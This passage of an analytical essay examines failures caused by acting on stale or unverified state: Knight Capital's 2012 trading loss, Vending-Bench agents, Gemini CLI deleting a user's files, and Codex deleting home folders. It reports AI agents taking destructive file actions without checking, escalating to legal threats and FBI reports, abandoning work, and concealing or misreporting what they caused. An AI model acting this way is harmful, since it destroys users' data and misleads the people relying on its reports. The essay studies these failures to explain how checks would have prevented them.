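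An old feature of the router, Power Peg, kept a running count of the shares already bought or sold for each customer order. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left its code in place. In 2005, Knight moved the counting step to an earlier part of the program and did not test Power Peg again. Power Peg could no longer detect when an order was complete, but this did no harm as long as nobody ran it.

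In July 2012, Knight installed new router code for a New York Stock Exchange program due to start on August 1. The new code reused an order marker that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician failed to copy the code to one of the router's eight servers, and Knight had no procedure for a second person to check the installation.

| August 1, 2012 | What was true | What the router or staff relied on | What they did |
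|---|---|---|---|
| From 8:01 AM | The eighth server still had the old code | 97 automatic emails that mentioned "Power Peg disabled" | Staff, who did not normally review such emails, took no action |
| After the market opened at 9:30 AM | Exchanges were completing customers' orders | The eighth server had no count of completed shares | The server kept sending new orders |
| Soon afterwards | Knight was building up billions of dollars in unwanted positions | A monitoring tool that ran late and did not show trading limits | Senior staff saw a large position, but the router stayed connected |
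| During the search for the cause | The other seven servers were working correctly | A mistaken diagnosis | Staff removed the new code from those seven, which activated Power Peg there too |
| After about 45 minutes | Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of some stocks and sold about $3.15 billion of others | The size of the positions | Knight stopped the orders |

The router turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades totaling 397 million shares, and Knight lost more than $460 million.

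The cause was a broken feedback path. The exchanges reported each trade, and another part of Knight's system recognised that the customers' orders were complete, but that information did not reach the router. The router's code never consulted the database, so keeping the database up to date would not have helped. A query about any of the 212 orders would have shown that the order was complete, so the router would have stopped if it had checked before sending each new order.

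Knight had no limit to keep the small orders sent for one customer from adding up to more than the customer had asked for. The SEC faulted it for having no control that compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it. Idempotency keys on the small orders would not have helped, because each was a new order and would have had a new key.

Knight had a second reading of what was happening from its monitoring tool. The unwanted shares accumulated in an account with a $2 million limit, but the limit was not linked to anything that could stop orders. Staff had to remember the limits and act on what they saw. A read-back is of little use if it is not connected to the decision to act again, especially when the program averages almost 1,500 trades a second.

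The order also describes an earlier error that is a clearer example of acting on out-of-date data. In October 2011, Knight ran a weekend test of its disaster recovery. One trading desk was still using the test data when the market opened on Monday, and Knight lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight added a check of the test data to a checklist for that procedure, but the SEC notes that Knight still had no general way to test whether its systems were relying on stale data.

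The order came from a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings. The SEC was deciding whether Knight had adequate controls, so the order concentrates on the missing ones. But it traces the faulty code from 2003 to the day of the losses in enough detail to make the broken count a convincing explanation for them.

### Vending-Bench and the expected delivery date

Backlund and Petersson (2025), in *Vending-Bench*, tested whether agents could run a small business over many simulated days. Their company, Andon Labs, gave each agent $500 and a simulated vending machine that cost $2 a day. The agent ordered products by email and directed a second agent, which put the products in the machine. Each model had five runs of up to 2,000 messages. Many of the failures began in the same way:

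1. The agent orders products, and the supplier's confirmation gives an expected arrival date.
2. On the morning of that date, the products are still on their way, because deliveries can come later in the day. The agent assumes that they have arrived.
3. The agent tells the second agent to fill the machine. The second agent reports an error because the storeroom does not contain the products.
4. The products arrive later that day, and the agent gets an email about it.
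5. By then, the agent is trying to solve a problem that does not exist.

The agent did not check the storeroom inventory, though it could have done so at any time. A check in the morning would have shown that the products had not arrived, and one later in the day would have shown that they had. Backlund and Petersson point out that a person could have recovered by waiting for the email or checking again.

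Lag in the records played no part, and neither did a broken feedback path, since the error message was accurate and the arrival email came. The agents had treated a forecast as an observation, and most then failed to look again. Several runs became much worse than the original mistake:

| Model | What the agent took to be true | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, shortest run | The business would fail after ten days without sales | Declared the business closed, then tried to report the continuing $2 fee to the FBI |
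| o3-mini, worst run | Products still in transit had arrived | Looked for someone to contact, later wrote its tool calls as plain text and made no working call for about 1,300 messages |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | It had almost no money left | Gave up with about half its starting money |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | The supplier had taken its money and sent nothing | Emailed the supplier every day with growing legal threats |
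| Gemini 2.0 Flash | The business had failed | Stopped working, then noticed the date on an email and filled the machine |

Claude 3.5 Haiku's run involved a stale observation in the strict sense. Haiku checked the storeroom once, before the products arrived, correctly found nothing, and never checked again. In one email, it complained of 77 days of fees and demanded $30,926.50, including a refund of $272.50 for products that had been delivered. The inventory was current, unlike the list in the four-charge run, and only Haiku's memory of it was out of date.

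Gemini 2.0 Flash recovered by comparing the time of its failed attempt to fill the machine with the time of the supplier's arrival email. The email came later, so the attempt had been too early. Comparing timestamps could have exposed the extra charges in the four-charge run in the same way.

Backlund and Petersson considered whether the agents failed because their limited memory filled up. Across nine models, the day memory filled and the day sales stopped were only weakly correlated (0.167). Claude 3.5 Sonnet's sales stopped an average of 51 days after its memory filled. A full memory is therefore unlikely to explain the failures as a whole, though nine models is a small sample. Backlund and Petersson do not report how many runs failed because of a misread delivery.

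The models are also from early 2025 or before. *AutoVend* (2026), a newer test of agents that run vending machines, lists a successor, Vending-Bench 2, that lasts a simulated year. *AutoVend* also warns that "terminal outcomes alone reveal little about why agents succeed or fail", so a higher bank balance in a newer test would not show whether agents had stopped assuming that deliveries arrive on time.

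### Gemini CLI and the folder that did not exist

In July 2025, a product manager named Anuraag Gupta was trying out Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent for the command line, on a Windows computer. He asked it to rename the folder it was working in and move the files into a new one called "anuraag_xyz project". The news report reproduced in AI Incident Database's *Google's Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses "Catastrophic" Failure* (2025) retells his published account:

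| Step | What was true | What the agent took to be true | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | The agent could not rename the folder it was working in | The same | Proposed creating a new folder and moving the files there |
| Create | The command failed, so there was no new folder | The new folder existed | Went on to the next step |
| Move | The files had no folder to go to | Each file was moving into the new folder | Ran the move commands |
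| Undo | The new folder did not exist | The files were in it | Tried to move the files back, failed and told Gupta that it had lost his data |

According to Gupta's analysis, the missing check was a read after the write. A local disk has almost no visibility lag, so listing the folders after the creation command would have shown immediately that the new one was missing. It is less clear what the creation command returned. In its apology, the agent guessed that the command had "likely failed silently", in which case the acknowledgement was also misleading.

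People also disagree about what happened to the files. Gupta explains that when the destination folder does not exist, the Windows move command renames the file instead. Each file would then have taken the same name and overwritten the one before it, leaving only the last. He also wrote that he knew almost nothing about how the Windows tool works and had done the analysis with the help of AI. Several people doubted his explanation in a discussion of his post on Hacker News, a forum for programmers, a copy of which is on the site frontpage. One wrote that Windows refuses to move several files onto a single name. Another pointed out that overwriting would have left one file with the folder's name, and that the recorded output shows no such file.

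Checking was harder because the agent was not allowed to search outside its project folder, and the new folder was supposed to be next to the project folder. A request to list that location might have been refused, but even a refusal would have been useful, because an agent that cannot confirm that a destination exists has good reason not to move the only copy of somebody's files there. The same limit affects the final report, because the agent had searched only a folder it had just emptied and could not know whether the files were gone or somewhere else.

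The Windows move command supports a simple form of conditional write. If the destination ends with a backslash, the command treats it as a folder and fails if that folder doesn't exist. One commenter tested this and got an error, with no files moved. Using the backslash, the agent would not have needed a separate check for the folder. Copying the files and deleting the originals only after finding the copies would also have worked.

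### File deletions by Codex in 2026

More capable models have also deleted files by mistake. In July 2026, Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, quoted Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI on "a handful of reports" that GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted files. Most of these cases happened when users ran Codex with full access to the computer and without its protections. The model tried to change HOME, a setting that normally holds the location of the user's personal folder, to point to a temporary folder. It then deleted the personal folder by mistake.

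The statement does not describe out-of-date data or a repeated action. The Codex incident resembles the Gemini case because in both, an agent set something up and then ran a destructive command that depended on it. Printing the value of HOME just before the deletion would have shown whether the command would remove a temporary folder or the user's own files. However, limits on Gemini CLI's access kept it from looking for the lost files, while the lack of limits on Codex let one wrong command reach every file the user owned.

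### Why incident reports cannot give a rate

These cases don't show how often such failures happen, partly because only certain failures are made public. According to AWS's *Post-Event Summaries*, the company publishes an account when an event has broad and significant effects on customers, such as the failure of a large share of requests to a service. A race between two programs that damaged one customer's records would not qualify. The SEC investigated Knight because the losses were enormous and a rule applied. Gupta published his account because he found the failure striking.

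Counting the published reports does not help much either. The AI Incident Database entry for Gupta's case, *Google Gemini CLI Reportedly Deletes User Files After Misinterpreting Command Sequence*, is based on one news report. The database groups later incidents with the same causes, harms and AI system under the first one, so a hundred similar losses could appear as a single incident. The OECD's entry, *Google Gemini CLI AI Flaws Lead to Data Loss and Security Risks* (2025), has an AI-written summary and combines the file loss with a separate security flaw that let attackers steal data.

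Calculating a rate also requires the number of times that nothing went wrong. Suppose "a handful" means five deletions. The reports would then be consistent with people having used Codex in that way 10,000 times, a rate of one in 2,000, or 10 million times, a rate of one in 2 million. The first rate would be a reason to stop using the tool that way, while many people would accept the second for work that has a backup.

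Near misses are just as hard to count. If an Enactor with an out-of-date check had stopped before reaching an endpoint with a newer plan, it would have caused no outage, so customers would have noticed nothing. Knight's old code had been missing its count of executed shares for seven years before anything activated it. A long record without incidents can mean that a system is safe or that the conditions for a failure have not yet occurred together.

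Reports about agents are also weaker because people often learn the cause by asking the agent. In the Hacker News discussion, one user described Claude redoing a task that its to-do list already marked as finished, deleting the existing database files and writing new ones. When the user asked why, Claude answered that it had thought it was supposed to do the task. Another commenter objected that a model asked for its reasons produces only what a person might plausibly answer. The log of commands is better evidence. The database entry for Gupta's case links to a record of the whole session, which let readers test his explanation.

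The failures that reach the public are also hard to miss, such as an outage, a huge loss or an empty folder. Duplicate charges and false reports of success are usually hard to notice. LIMBO's agents usually gave no hint of the duplicates they had caused. If the same thing happens at a real company, a customer reading a bank statement may be the first to notice. The company refunds the charge, and the case may never appear in an incident database.
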